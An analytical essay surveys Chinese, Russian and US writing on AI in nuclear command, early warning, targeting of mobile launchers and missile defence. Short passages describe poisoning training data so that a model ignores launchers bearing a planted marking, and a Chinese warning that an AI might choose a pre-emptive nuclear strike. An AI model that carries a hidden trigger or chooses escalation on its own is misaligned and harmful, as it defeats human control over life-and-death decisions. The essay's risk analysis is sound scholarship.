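Some Chinese scholars expect AI advice to make nuclear war less likely. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders credible information about a rival they don't trust. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement. But Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, warned that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and lead people to doubt the systems in an emergency.

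### Russian command automation and missile maintenance

The European Leadership Network's survey of Russian writing quotes Vasily Burenok, who heads a military research institute and the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He calls AI one of the main areas of scientific and technological progress. He was summarising the possible uses of AI in warfare generally, so the remark is only weak evidence of his views on AI in nuclear command.

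Other authors in the survey write that faster warfare makes it urgent to improve commanders' decisions "using the available automated systems". They warn that the large amounts of data commanders need are varied and contradictory. For example, two reports might place the same enemy unit in different towns, and the software would have to choose between them.

The phrase "available automated systems" probably refers to fixed-rule software, because Russian specialists distinguish automation from what they call "intellectualisation", in which a machine learns and adapts. The Russian military's encyclopaedic dictionary gives AI a broader role that includes recommending decisions and automatically creating and issuing commands. The entry describes what the technology could do, and gives no sign that Russia intends to let software issue nuclear orders.

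The Russian research most directly connected to nuclear weapons is about maintenance. One study in the survey presents a model for diagnosing faults in Strategic Missile Forces equipment. The model weights each measurement by how much it shows about the equipment's condition, so that technicians know which readings to focus on.

Maintenance software can influence a nuclear decision because leaders need to know how many missiles will work. If the software marked healthy missiles as faulty, a leader might underestimate how many could still fire after an attack and feel more pressure to launch early. If it missed faults, the leader might be too confident in a retaliation that would partly fail. The study is about diagnosing faults, not about software that advises anyone on nuclear use.

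### Planning a state's own strikes

Targeting can mean planning a state's own strikes or finding an opponent's hidden forces. The US planning process is partly public. According to the official handbook that Saalman cites, STRATCOM and other commands nominate, check and select an adversary's strategic facilities as targets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) treats "adaptive targeting", which generally means revising strike plans as the situation changes, as part of the nuclear command system. Neither document establishes that AI now selects American nuclear targets.

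In *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter for the PIR Center, a Moscow research organisation, Dmitry Stefanovich makes the stronger claim that AI "is already being used to enhance targeting". He includes counterforce targeting, which means aiming at an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system. He doesn't name a country or program, or say whether the weapons are nuclear or conventional.

Conventional examples are easier to find than nuclear ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) cites Israel's "Gospel" system, which processes battlefield data to produce tactical recommendations. It also reports that Ukraine uses AI for intelligence analysis and reconnaissance.

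These examples only partly carry over to nuclear planning. An army that strikes many targets a day can check the results and correct its software, but planners couldn't learn that way from nuclear strikes. Nuclear planners also work on many of their targets in peacetime, so AI would save them comparatively little time on fixed targets such as missile silos and air bases. It could make a much bigger difference against mobile weapons, which states rely on to survive a first strike.

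### How tracking could threaten retaliation

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Mobile missiles and submarines provide it by hiding. To destroy a force of mobile missiles, an attacker would need to do the following:

1. Collect images and signals over the whole area where the launchers might be.
2. Pick out the launchers from ordinary trucks and decoys.
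3. Follow each launcher as it moves.
4. Send its position to a weapon quickly enough for the weapon to hit it.
5. Destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time, before the rest can fire.
6. Shoot down the missiles that the surviving launchers do fire.

AI could help most with recognising launchers, because satellites and drones produce more images than people can examine. It could also predict where a launcher will go next and direct a satellite to the right area. Each of these uses would shorten the time between sighting a launcher and striking it.

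Recognition software alone would produce many false matches. In a hypothetical country with 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy trucks, a program that recognises 99 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 other trucks. Only about 9 percent of the flagged vehicles would be real targets. The attacker would need other sensors to check them, or enough weapons to hit more than a thousand places.

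A further difficulty is that launchers move. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within a circle whose radius grows by a kilometre every minute. The table assumes open country and a warhead that destroys any launcher within five kilometres. Both assumptions are simplifications. Confining the launcher to roads would reduce the number of warheads needed, but the gaps between circular blast areas would increase it.

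| Time since last sighting | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 sq km | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 707 sq km | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 sq km | 36 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 sq km | 144 |

An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Even if the attacker knew exactly where a mobile launcher was at the moment of firing, it would need dozens of warheads to be sure of hitting the launcher. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher during the flight, and the missile would need some way to receive new coordinates and change course. Firing from a nearby submarine would shorten the flight, as would using aircraft or drones already overhead, if they survived the air defences.

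The attacker also has to succeed against almost every launcher. If each of 100 launchers had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, ten would survive on average. At 99 percent, an average of one would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 percent. In practice the results would not be independent. A new kind of camouflage that hid one launcher from the recognition program might hide all of them, and the attacker could not test for this in advance.

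An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers still faces a 63 percent risk that at least one nuclear missile survives, which is a strong reason not to attack. But the defender expects to lose 99 of the 100 launchers and may decide to fire before that happens.

Chen and Zhu made a similar argument without the numbers. They wrote that AI could weaken deterrence without destroying China's ability to retaliate, if it made the threat of retaliation less credible. They reported Chinese and Russian concern that American technology would find and lock on to mobile launchers. Leaders might then face a "dilemma" between attacking too early and losing the war.

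Chen and Zhu's remedies included stronger silos, deception, attacks on the enemy's sensors, and adversarial networks, which can generate false data to mislead image recognition. Better camouflage is fairly safe. Attacking sensors is much more dangerous, because the other side might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. They conceded that these measures could intensify the rivalry and lead to accidental escalation.

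### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks light and most radio signals, so an attacker usually has to listen for them. AI can help separate a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of whales, waves and merchant ships. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry more listening equipment into the ocean, and might in principle follow a submarine out of port. But software can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up, and a detected submarine may still escape before a weapon arrives.

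According to Saalman, a 2024 paper from a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, describes AI, quantum computing, advanced sensing and autonomous systems as serious threats to American missile submarines. It proposes considering a mobile intercontinental missile to supplement them.

The American paper presents mobile launchers as a way to protect weapons, six years after Chen and Zhu worried that AI would expose such launchers. Each paper doubts a way of hiding weapons that its own country depends on. As Saalman describes them, neither paper shows that an enemy can reliably track the weapons, and neither states government policy. Their shared assumption that AI will improve detection still matters, because leaders will build new weapons in response to a danger they expect as well as one that already exists.

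### What the SIPRI survey found

Saalman's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), published in February 2026, is one of the few attempts to list the weapons and support systems that might already use AI. It covers China, India and the United States, but not Russia. Saalman used official documents for national policy where she could, and technical papers, media reports and industry sources for the weapons themselves. She grouped the systems by what AI might do in them, such as guidance, planning or maintenance.

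Saalman found that the United States publishes the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China "a distant second". Public information about individual weapons is more evenly spread among the countries, because manufacturers, engineers and journalists in each one write about them. She proposes starting talks with these lists of functions, since governments may find it easier to discuss what a program does than what "human control" means.

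The survey's executive summary makes stronger claims than its chapters. Under a heading about AI, it states that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles. In the chapter on China, Saalman writes that AI "has the potential" to improve the guidance of the DF-26's missile family, and that pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships. She writes that two Chinese bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", and that China's submarine-launched missiles do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI. The chapter supports claims about where AI would be useful and where engineers are working on it, but not the claim that it is in service.

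The American evidence is firmer, but much of it concerns maintenance. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident submarine missile, and she writes that the land-based Minuteman III missile does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. For the B-52 bomber, she cites data analysis that assists mission planning and drones that inspect the aircraft's surface. She infers that the B-2 bomber probably has similar aids because it needs similar capabilities.

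We may learn little about nuclear targeting from a "nuclear-related" system. The F-35 fighter, for example, can carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb, and the office that manages the aircraft chose the company C3 AI to supply predictive software that helps keep it ready to fly. Nothing in Saalman's description suggests that the software helps choose targets.

Her sources also include company web pages and news reports about secret weapons. Manufacturers have a reason to call their products intelligent, and journalists may repeat the word without learning what the software does. The survey is most useful for deciding where to look, and is weaker evidence of what any nuclear force has installed.

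### Complaints about missile defence and counterforce

Russian objections to American missile defence are mainly about retaliation, and AI is a smaller part of the argument. Stefanovich writes that AI can make interceptors perform better and help them tell real warheads from decoys. He also expects it to improve counterforce strikes and "left-of-launch" defence, which means stopping a missile before launch. But he also thinks that AI in nuclear command can strengthen deterrence by making retaliation certain, and that better early warning is stabilising.

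The concern about missile defence is clearer when counterforce is considered too, because a shield that would be nearly useless against a full attack might look effective against the warheads left after a first strike. In another invented example, a country has 300 nuclear warheads and its opponent has a shield that can stop 50. If the country fires all 300, 250 get through. If the opponent first destroys 85 percent of them on the ground, only 45 remain, and the shield could stop them all.

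In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the main limits of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He would do so only if Washington did the same and avoided steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence". The PIR Center chapter links any further extension to American behaviour on missile defence and Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. Putin's statement, as quoted in the chapter, does not mention AI.

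The United States replies that a shield protects its own ability to retaliate. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll quoted the executive order behind Golden Dome, which calls for a shield that "guarantees a second-strike capability". An enemy that could not disarm the United States would have less reason to attack first.

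That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The same order calls for defence against "any foreign aerial attack", which would include a Russian or Chinese retaliatory strike. A shield can protect American retaliation while weakening everyone else's. How much it weakens theirs depends on how well it works, which the order cannot guarantee. Attackers can add warheads and decoys, and Stefanovich notes that hypersonic weapons improve the chance of getting past defences. Russia's deputy foreign minister has said much the same about Russian weapons. That fits poorly with fear of the shield, though Moscow may be thinking of how the shield could develop.

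Chinese complaints about American AI usually avoid naming the United States, as in China's 2025 appeal to "major countries" at the UN. Chen and Zhu were more direct about American tracking, though they wrote as academics. Chinese engineers also work on missile defence technology. Saalman cites a report that the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy has developed AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which an interceptor would need to know. Russia has long had missile defences around Moscow. Both countries worry about a much larger American system, but don't object to missile defence itself.

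Stefanovich's evidence also suggests that a disarming strike with conventional weapons would be difficult. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian bombers, air bases and early warning radars, which shows that conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces. But he concludes that such attacks are likely to disrupt and degrade their targets rather than destroy them completely, because complete destruction takes a lot of time and munitions. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have little time and few munitions.

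### American claims about Chinese "kill chains"

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, says that PLA writings reveal "an aggressive push toward AI-enabled 'kill chains'" and autonomous weapons. According to the Washington Times (2025), he argues that this push is hard to reconcile with Xi's promise to President Biden about human control of nuclear weapons. He fears that in a crisis an opponent might misjudge whether people or AI controlled a given Chinese system.

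Wortzel wrote as a private analyst, but American commanders have drawn a similar contrast. In August 2024 Cotton said that American forces prohibited AI from authorising nuclear operations, while China and Russia, in the newspaper's paraphrase, "may not" do so. China and Russia have both since affirmed human control in some form.

China's promise, as worded, is compatible with its AI-enabled kill chains. Xi's statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Wortzel places the push for AI at the "operational and tactical levels", well below that decision. The United States also keeps a stricter rule for nuclear use while it adopts AI for conventional planning and intelligence, as it did for Iran. If China's AI-enabled kill chains are destabilising, Beijing can argue that American ones are too.

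Wortzel's worry about misreading is harder to dismiss, because some weapons can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Saalman describes China's DF-ZF glide vehicle as one of them. If AI helped find a target for a conventionally armed DF-ZF, an opponent watching the missile prepare for launch might not know which warhead it carried, or whether the promise of human control applied. American aircraft that carry both kinds of weapon pose the same problem for China.

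Wortzel also calls the PLA's adoption of AI "spotty" and argues that its command structure will slow it down, because political commissars share authority equally with commanders. Needing a commissar's agreement may handicap a commander in a conventional battle, but in a nuclear crisis the commissar could be a useful check on a machine's advice, if willing to question it.

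## Where have Chinese experts warned of too much trust in AI?

Chinese specialists have written a good deal about why military AI does not deserve full trust, but much less about commanders who might trust it anyway. They warn that models are opaque, that an enemy can corrupt the data, that fast software leaves little time to decide, and that AI could make a crisis harder to control. Few of the Chinese writers whose work is known in English discuss the people using AI, and some of those few worry that officers would refuse to believe its output.

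Four surveys cover most of what outsiders know of this literature. Su and Yuan's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) translates passages from dozens of Chinese articles and prints the originals beside them. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare but identifies the writers only by institution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) deals specifically with nuclear forces. The newest is Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026).

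The surveys are not independent of one another. Jingdong Yuan co-wrote the 2023 survey, and three of the four risks he lists in 2026 repeat its wording almost exactly, though he also cites Chinese articles from 2024 and 2025. Yuan's brief, the Jamestown Foundation survey and Richter and Tom's study of early warning all seem to cite the same *PLA Daily* article of 20 July 2021, although Richter and Tom credit it to one expert and Yuan names three authors, Xu Lin, Lo Bingchi and Fan Huafeng.

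### Officers who defer and officers who refuse

The most direct warning comes from Wu Xiaoning, Zhao Zhengrong and Bao Jiancai, who wrote in the magazine *Military Digest* in 2022 that, according to a large body of research, AI "cannot be fully trusted in the use of nuclear weapons". It might, they warn, choose a pre-emptive strike if it calculated that its side would come out ahead. They do say that if computers always processed data quickly and accurately, leaders should use AI to remove errors from their assessment of a situation before using strategic weapons.

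This warning is about nuclear weapons, but it is limited evidence of Chinese concern about overtrust. The article is about Russian military AI, so it may be repeating Russian views. It also warns of a machine that chooses war, which is a different problem from an officer who fails to question a machine's advice.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021 that "intelligent" early warning makes it difficult for people to intervene and stop a false alarm, which greatly increases the risk of misjudgement (in Su and Yuan's translation). They could mean that the software works too fast, that nobody can trace the error, or that officers will defer to the result, though only the last would be overtrust in the strict sense.

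Many of the defence experts in Bresnick's review worry about militaries delegating decisions to machines. A government can forbid this by requiring people to make every decision, but those people can still get into the habit of deferring to the machines.

An April 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Yuan, Gao and Zhang discussed how far software should make decisions in "intelligent command". It is the only source Su and Yuan cite for what they call a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some officers that AI should only assist command at the strategic level, and that people should keep the final say even if the technology advances rapidly. The consensus may well exist, since none of the authors Su and Yuan translate argues for letting a machine decide on nuclear use.

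Other writers worry about too little trust. In 2020 Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin wrote in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* that people would be unlikely to believe an instruction that an AI system could not explain. They thought more autonomous launchers were technically achievable, but listed the military's lack of trust among the obstacles, along with reliability, law and public opinion. Saalman reports a similar warning from Lu Chuanying that people may come to doubt an opaque nuclear control system in an emergency.

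An officer who ignores a correct warning can do as much harm as one who believes a false one. Fear of too little trust also leads to different remedies than fear of too much. A military that expects its officers to disbelieve the software may train them to follow it, or add explanations that make its output more persuasive. Unless the software also becomes more reliable, these measures will lead officers to trust it too much.

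In a 2022 article in *Ship Electronic Engineering*, Wang Yuanhang examined American army command software, including a project called Deep Green. It was meant to take over much of the staff's calculation and forecasting and to generate several plans. The commander would then pick the best one "without having to care about the specific details". Wang presents this as a way to speed up command and apparently sees no danger in it. But the design invites commanders to defer to the software, and a commander who does not look at the details cannot notice when its assessment of the enemy is wrong.

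### Opaque models

Wu Xiaolong and his co-authors connect AI's opacity directly to nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, and that an unpredictable technology makes accidents and mistakes more likely. In their view, a system must be reliable, and other people must also be able to trust its explanations.

Bresnick found a similar argument in the articles he reviewed. Some authors fear that poorly understood AI will show "unexpected behavior" and make nuclear command and communications less reliable, raising the risk of an accidental nuclear conflict. Others write that competition could lead countries to deploy military AI before testing it properly.

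Yuan also argues that in a crisis, neither side could easily work out why the other's AI had reached a decision or predict what it might do next. He cites a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong in the Chinese journal *Global Review* and an essay by the American scholar Michael Horowitz, so it is unclear how much of the argument originated with Chinese experts.

The Chinese authors mostly treat AI's opacity as a cause of error or disbelief, but it can also cause overtrust. An officer who knows that a program reported a launch because of one bright spot above the clouds can ask whether the spot is sunlight. An officer who doesn't know the reason can only accept or reject the whole report, based mainly on how often the program has been right before. That record will come mostly from routine missile tests and satellite launches, so even a perfect one is a poor guide to how the program will perform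 during an attack or when someone is trying to deceive it.

### Thin, false and poisoned data

Engineers have complained about the data available for military AI. In 2022 Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin wrote in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* that command software has few examples to learn from, and that these often lack labels showing which judgement was correct. They added that the models for assessing threats and assigning targets had not been tested on real combat data and were not reliable enough for practical use.

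They were writing about military command in general. The Jamestown Foundation survey describes a Chinese observer who applies the same point to nuclear forces, where data are scarcer and harder to obtain, so models are likely to give unreliable results.

Zhao and his co-authors suggest using online war games, with help from civilian society, to generate large amounts of training data. But the players would know that nobody could die, so a model trained on their moves might learn how people play a game and still wrongly predict what a frightened leader would do in a real crisis.

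An enemy can also corrupt data deliberately, in at least two ways. It can deceive a finished model by changing what the sensors see, for example by altering the appearance of a missile launcher, or it can poison the model earlier by adding false examples to its training data. The *PLA Daily* article of July 2021, as the Jamestown Foundation summarises it, describes an adversary that hides or reveals information according to how a model weighs it. The survey calls this data poisoning, but the description also fits deception of a finished model.

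Su and Yuan describe data poisoning in the usual sense. They write that opponents or third parties will try to "contaminate" training data so that an intelligence system classifies things wrongly, and that the system's warnings are often hard to verify in the real world. This is one of the more specific nuclear warnings because they are discussing the command systems of nuclear powers.

The survey's footnote probably credits the passage to the wrong people. It cites page 14 of a 2021 article by Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan on AI in national defence, but that article runs from page 87 to page 92. Page 14 fits the article by Chen, Ge and Song, which the survey cites elsewhere at pages 11 and 16. That article's title also contains the odd phrase "intelligent intelligence", which appears in the passage. Yuan later cites Xu, Wu and Tang for much the same claim. If Chen, Ge and Song wrote the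 passage, two of the survey's most specific warnings, about false alarms and poisoned data, come from a single article.

Poisoned data can lead even careful users to trust a program too much. Suppose an enemy plants images that teach a program to ignore any launcher with a certain marking on its roof. If none of the test images shows that marking, the program will pass its tests, and officers will have a good reason to trust it. It will then miss the enemy's launchers once they are painted with the marking. Testing helps much less against an enemy who knows what the tests leave out than it does against ordinary mistakes.

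Software can also mislead people when it works as intended. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, wrote about AI and nuclear risk in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* in October 2021. According to the Jamestown Foundation, their article warns about fake video or audio of senior leaders, planted where another country's intelligence service would collect it. A program could transcribe and summarise such a recording accurately and still give that country's leaders a false picture of their enemy's intentions.

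In a 2022 article in the *Journal of International Security Studies*, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting listed automated political propaganda, accidents and deliberate interference with military AI among the sources of false signals that could lead to bad decisions.

### Less time for doubt

Cai and Dai also warn that AI-based intelligence and surveillance could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make unintended escalation more likely. Xu, Wu and Tang write about military systems more broadly. They warn that AI may act too quickly for the complexity of war, and may fail to distinguish a threat from a fault in the system itself, as a warning officer must do when an alarm sounds.

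Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng also cite time pressure in arguing that AI could push leaders to strike first. They add that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. A government might then use software it knew it should not trust.

The analysts at the National University of Defense Technology say AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear command systems so quickly that the victim would have little time to detect the attack, warn its leaders and work out who was responsible. They think this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a country with a launch-on-warning posture. China's interest in early warning counterstrike makes their concern relevant to China itself, whether or not they intended that.

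Su and Yuan list shorter decision-making time among the benefits that the PLA sees in AI, and also among the risks. Both can be correct, because faster analysis can give a leader more time to decide, but it can also lead commanders to demand a faster answer. Suppose a leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and staff need six of them to analyse it, which leaves four for the decision. Software that does the analysis in one minute leaves nine. But if commanders then demand an answer within three minutes, the leader has only two minutes to decide, which is less than without the software.

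### Escalation through interacting systems

Bresnick found that almost every paper he reviewed that discussed AI and escalation contained a prediction that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to control. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and less controllable, and scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed. Other authors feared that autonomous weapons could push both sides towards "infinite escalation".

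Most of these warnings concern military AI in general. They usually apply to nuclear weapons because a conventional war might escalate into a nuclear one. Cai and Dai suggest this could start if the other side misinterprets the purpose of an AI system's actions. For example, a drone might follow a ship because its program had classified the ship as a threat, and the ship's captain might take this as preparation for an attack ordered in Beijing or Washington.

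Writing in the magazine *World Affairs* in 2019, Luo Xi described a more direct nuclear danger. She expected AI, cyber operations and nuclear command to be combined, with software helping to protect a country's own command system and search for weaknesses in the enemy's. The more advanced country could gain a large advantage from attacking first. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, other Chinese analysts expect a continuing race between the two sides to find and repair weaknesses. Some suggest backup networks and infrastructure that is harder for an attacker to map.

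In an April 2025 article for the news site *The Paper*, Zhang Gaosheng described several ways adding AI to nuclear command could increase the risk of escalation. Zhang is a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. A version on another Chinese site had a headline about a dangerous new era and a growing risk of misjudgement.

In *Global Review* in 2022, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu proposed the strictest remedy. They wanted the nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control systems, keep every launch platform under human control, and agree that people must strictly control the decision to launch. Su and Yuan elsewhere describe Long as a PLA analyst. The ban would prevent officers from putting too much trust in AI inside nuclear command, but they could still receive misleading AI analysis from outside it, such as from a conventional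 intelligence unit.

### What the same literature hopes for

Much of the Chinese literature is enthusiastic about AI in command. Su and Yuan list four main benefits: more efficient data processing, a better picture of the battlefield, faster reactions and more realistic war games. Han Hongtao, writing in *National Defence Technology* in 2022, expected machine learning to help identify a nuclear attack sooner and predict an opponent's production and deployment of nuclear weapons. He also thought AI could protect command networks from interference and help them repair themselves.

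Chinese experts sometimes hope that AI will correct the commander. Wang Fengchun wrote in *Ordnance Industry Automation* in 2021 that intelligent command systems could help commanders break out of fixed thinking based on limited experience. This is almost the opposite of a warning about overtrust, since Wang sees the machine as a remedy for weak human judgement. Commanders do make mistakes from habit, but they also need experience to notice when a machine's answer makes no sense.

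Some authors see both risks and benefits. Cai and Dai warn about false signals and less time for decisions, but they also write that an intelligent command system could produce a relatively accurate picture of the battlefield and assign probabilities to all possible outcomes. These probabilities could help a commander compare options, but they could also encourage too much trust, because a forecast of 73 percent looks precise even when it is based on almost no relevant data.

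Two surveys may also present the same 2021 *Journal of Intelligence* article differently, one as optimistic and the other as worried. The Jamestown Foundation cites that journal and year for the hope that AI will distinguish false warnings from real ones and suggest responses to commanders. Su and Yuan quote Chen, Ge and Song, from the same journal and year, on false alarms that people cannot easily stop. Chen and his co-authors also wrote that using AI for nuclear intelligence was "already the only way" for major nuclear powers to innovate in that work, so they were warning about a technology that they expected their own country to adopt.

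### How typical are the worriers?

The largest count of Chinese writing on the subject suggests that engineers had priorities other than warning of too much trust in AI. The analysis covered 904 Chinese technical writings on AI and found that the Chinese writers were mainly concerned with false negatives, or missed attacks, whereas American military analysts paid more attention to false alarms. Richter and Tom cite it as published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018, and it is evidently Saalman's, in *Fear of False Negatives*.

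People who mainly fear missing an attack will tend to see a human check as a delay and worry little about an officer agreeing with the machine too readily. The finding therefore suggests that the warnings about trust were not typical of Chinese technical writing, at least in 2018.

The count is weaker evidence of Chinese military opinion as a whole. Technical papers show which problems engineers are working on, and an engineer whose job is to improve a sensor will naturally write about missed targets. Commanders and arms control scholars read different journals and ask different questions. The count also came before nearly all the warnings described here, and before China loaded its new missile silos. Chinese engineers have since published several studies on suppressing false alarms. Neither Richter and Tom nor Yuan cites a newer count, so it is hard to say whether the balance has changed.

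Bresnick's review has the opposite bias. He found near agreement among papers that discussed escalation, but people who choose that subject are more likely to be worried about it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 articles discuss military AI, 100 of them consider escalation, and 95 of those contain a warning. A reviewer could correctly report that almost every article on escalation contained a warning, even though more than 90 percent of the 1,000 articles contained none.

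The writers' backgrounds are uneven too. The table gives what the surveys reveal about them, which is often only the kind of publication.

| Writers and year | Background or outlet | Main worry | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Gao and Zhang, 2019 | PLA newspaper | How far software should decide | Military command |
| Luo Xi, 2019 | Foreign affairs magazine | AI combined with cyberattack | Nuclear |
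| Wu Xiaolong and colleagues, 2020 | Missile engineering journal | Opacity and disbelief | Nuclear |
| Chen Xi and colleagues, 2021 | Intelligence journal | False alarms that people cannot stop | Nuclear |
| Xu Lin and colleagues, 2021 | PLA newspaper | Deception and automated retaliation | Nuclear |
| Defence technology university analysts, 2021 | PLA university | Fast cyberattacks and fake recordings | Nuclear |
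| Xu Jing and colleagues, 2021 | Missile engineering journal | Speed | Military AI in general |
| Zhao Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Information security journal | Thin data | Military AI in general |
| Cai and Dai, 2022 | International relations journal | False signals and speed | Both |
| Wu Xiaoning and colleagues, 2022 | Military magazine | AI choosing to strike first | Nuclear |
| Long and Xu, 2022 | Long is a PLA analyst | Loss of human control | Both |
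| Zhang Gaosheng, 2025 | Foreign ministry think tank | Misjudgement and escalation | Nuclear |

People who work for the PLA or write in its press tend to discuss control, deception and escalation. Engineers write about reliability, data and explanation, and usually treat them as problems that better technology can solve. Civilian scholars pay more attention to how rivals might misread one another and what they might agree on. These are only tendencies, because the groups overlap. Officers at a defence university may be engineers, and a missile journal may publish social scientists.

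Bresnick says that most of the scholars he reviewed work for the PLA or for organisations in China's defence industry. This makes the literature more interesting than civilian peace research, because their institutions will build or use the systems. But he warns that none of it is authoritative PLA guidance. The surveys also don't identify any of the concerned experts as a commander of nuclear forces.

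The most senior officer quoted in Su and Yuan, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, was enthusiastic about AI. In 2017 Liu, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, predicted that AI would bring a profound military revolution and called for faster "intelligentization". *PLA Daily*, which printed two of the warnings, also ran an article in June 2022 whose headline called for AI to enter command and decision-making more quickly. A warning printed in the newspaper is therefore weak evidence that its leaders share the concern.

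Another group doubts that AI matters much for nuclear weapons. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that it could not fundamentally change whether the great powers' nuclear weapons would survive an attack or get through defences. Yuan reports some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear power has clearly shown an intention to apply AI to its nuclear weapons. Much the same sentence appears in the 2023 survey, but in 2026 that claim fits poorly with his own statement that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into nuclear command. Experts who believed the claim would have little reason to study how nuclear officers might use such a system.

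### Concern, messaging or control?

The simplest explanation is that the writers mean what they say. Their warnings often contain technical detail and admit Chinese weaknesses, which would be odd in propaganda. The warnings also seem to contradict official thinking. Bresnick explains that Chinese military theory treats crises as opportunities that a skilled government can control and exploit, and that PLA guidance from 2013 described measured escalation as a useful political tool. An officer who writes that AI will make escalation uncontrollable is questioning whether governments have that control, perhaps at some professional risk.

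Authors can sincerely hold a worry and still have copied it from one another or from foreign writers. In 2020 Wen Lihao and Long Kun drew on an article by the Western scholar James Johnson when they described how AI might enter nuclear forces. Su and Yuan note that Chinese writers know the Western debates well. If several Chinese authors took the same worry from the same English-language article, we learn less from their agreement than if each had reached it separately.

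Some of the warnings may also be meant for foreign readers. Zhang's employer, for example, serves the foreign ministry. Chinese analysts often write about American systems, and a general warning about AI can also serve as criticism of American plans. Chinese scholars suspect Washington of similar motives. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie wrote in 2021 that the United States joined talks on autonomous weapons partly to gain time for an absolute lead, and an American could make the same accusation about Chinese appeals for restraint.

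Chinese engineering journals are a poor way to persuade Washington, but their contents do reach it. Bresnick suggests that American officials use the scholars' worries to argue for talks with Beijing. Once Chinese authors know that American researchers read their work, even a sincere article can also be a message to Washington.

A third explanation is that the Communist Party wants to keep central control of the armed forces and dislikes machines for the same reason it dislikes independent generals. Su and Yuan think the Party's tradition of complete control over the military could reduce some of the risks of AI. They judge that politics shapes Chinese assessments of those risks more than technical considerations do, and cite the 2023 changes in the Rocket Force's leadership as a clear sign of this. The changes show that Beijing cares who commands its missiles, but they aren't evidence of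 its views on software.

A wish for central control could even make AI more attractive, because software might let leaders in Beijing see more of what distant units are doing and leave local officers with fewer decisions. Central control also offers no protection if the leader trusts the machine too much, since a leader who makes every nuclear decision personally can still believe a false report.

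The three explanations lead to different expectations, so better evidence could help to separate them:

- If professional concern drives the warnings, the PLA should be changing how officers work with AI. It might run exercises in which the software gives false advice and praise the officers who catch it, or buy tools that show the raw sensor data behind each conclusion.
- If messaging drives them, warnings should become more common before summits and UN votes, appear in English as well as Chinese, and be rare in material written only for officers.
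- If central control is the motive, new rules should limit what machines and junior officers can do without orders, but leave the advice that reaches top leaders unchecked.

Outsiders can observe parts of this, such as publication dates, procurement notices and reports of exercises in the military press. None of the four surveys tests the explanations in this way. Authors may also have different motives. An engineer who complains about missing data probably has a practical problem to solve, while a researcher at a foreign ministry institute has to consider how an article will look abroad.

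### Have the warnings reached official texts?

Parts of China's official statements resemble the experts' warnings. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, as Su and Yuan quote it, calls for efforts to ensure that people can suspend relevant weapon systems at any time. If China applied this to early warning, it would address the complaint that people cannot easily intervene. In October 2025 China's delegation told a UN General Assembly committee that military AI posed "huge risks", urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, and called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (quoted by Yuan).

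These texts are general. They do not mention an officer who accepts a machine's advice too readily, or explain what a reliable system would have to do. The November 2025 white paper's stated aim of preventing unauthorised actions fits a fear of losing control better than a fear of too much trust in AI.

Military guidance has changed even less. Richter and Tom found very little about false alarms in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon revise its approach to military crises.

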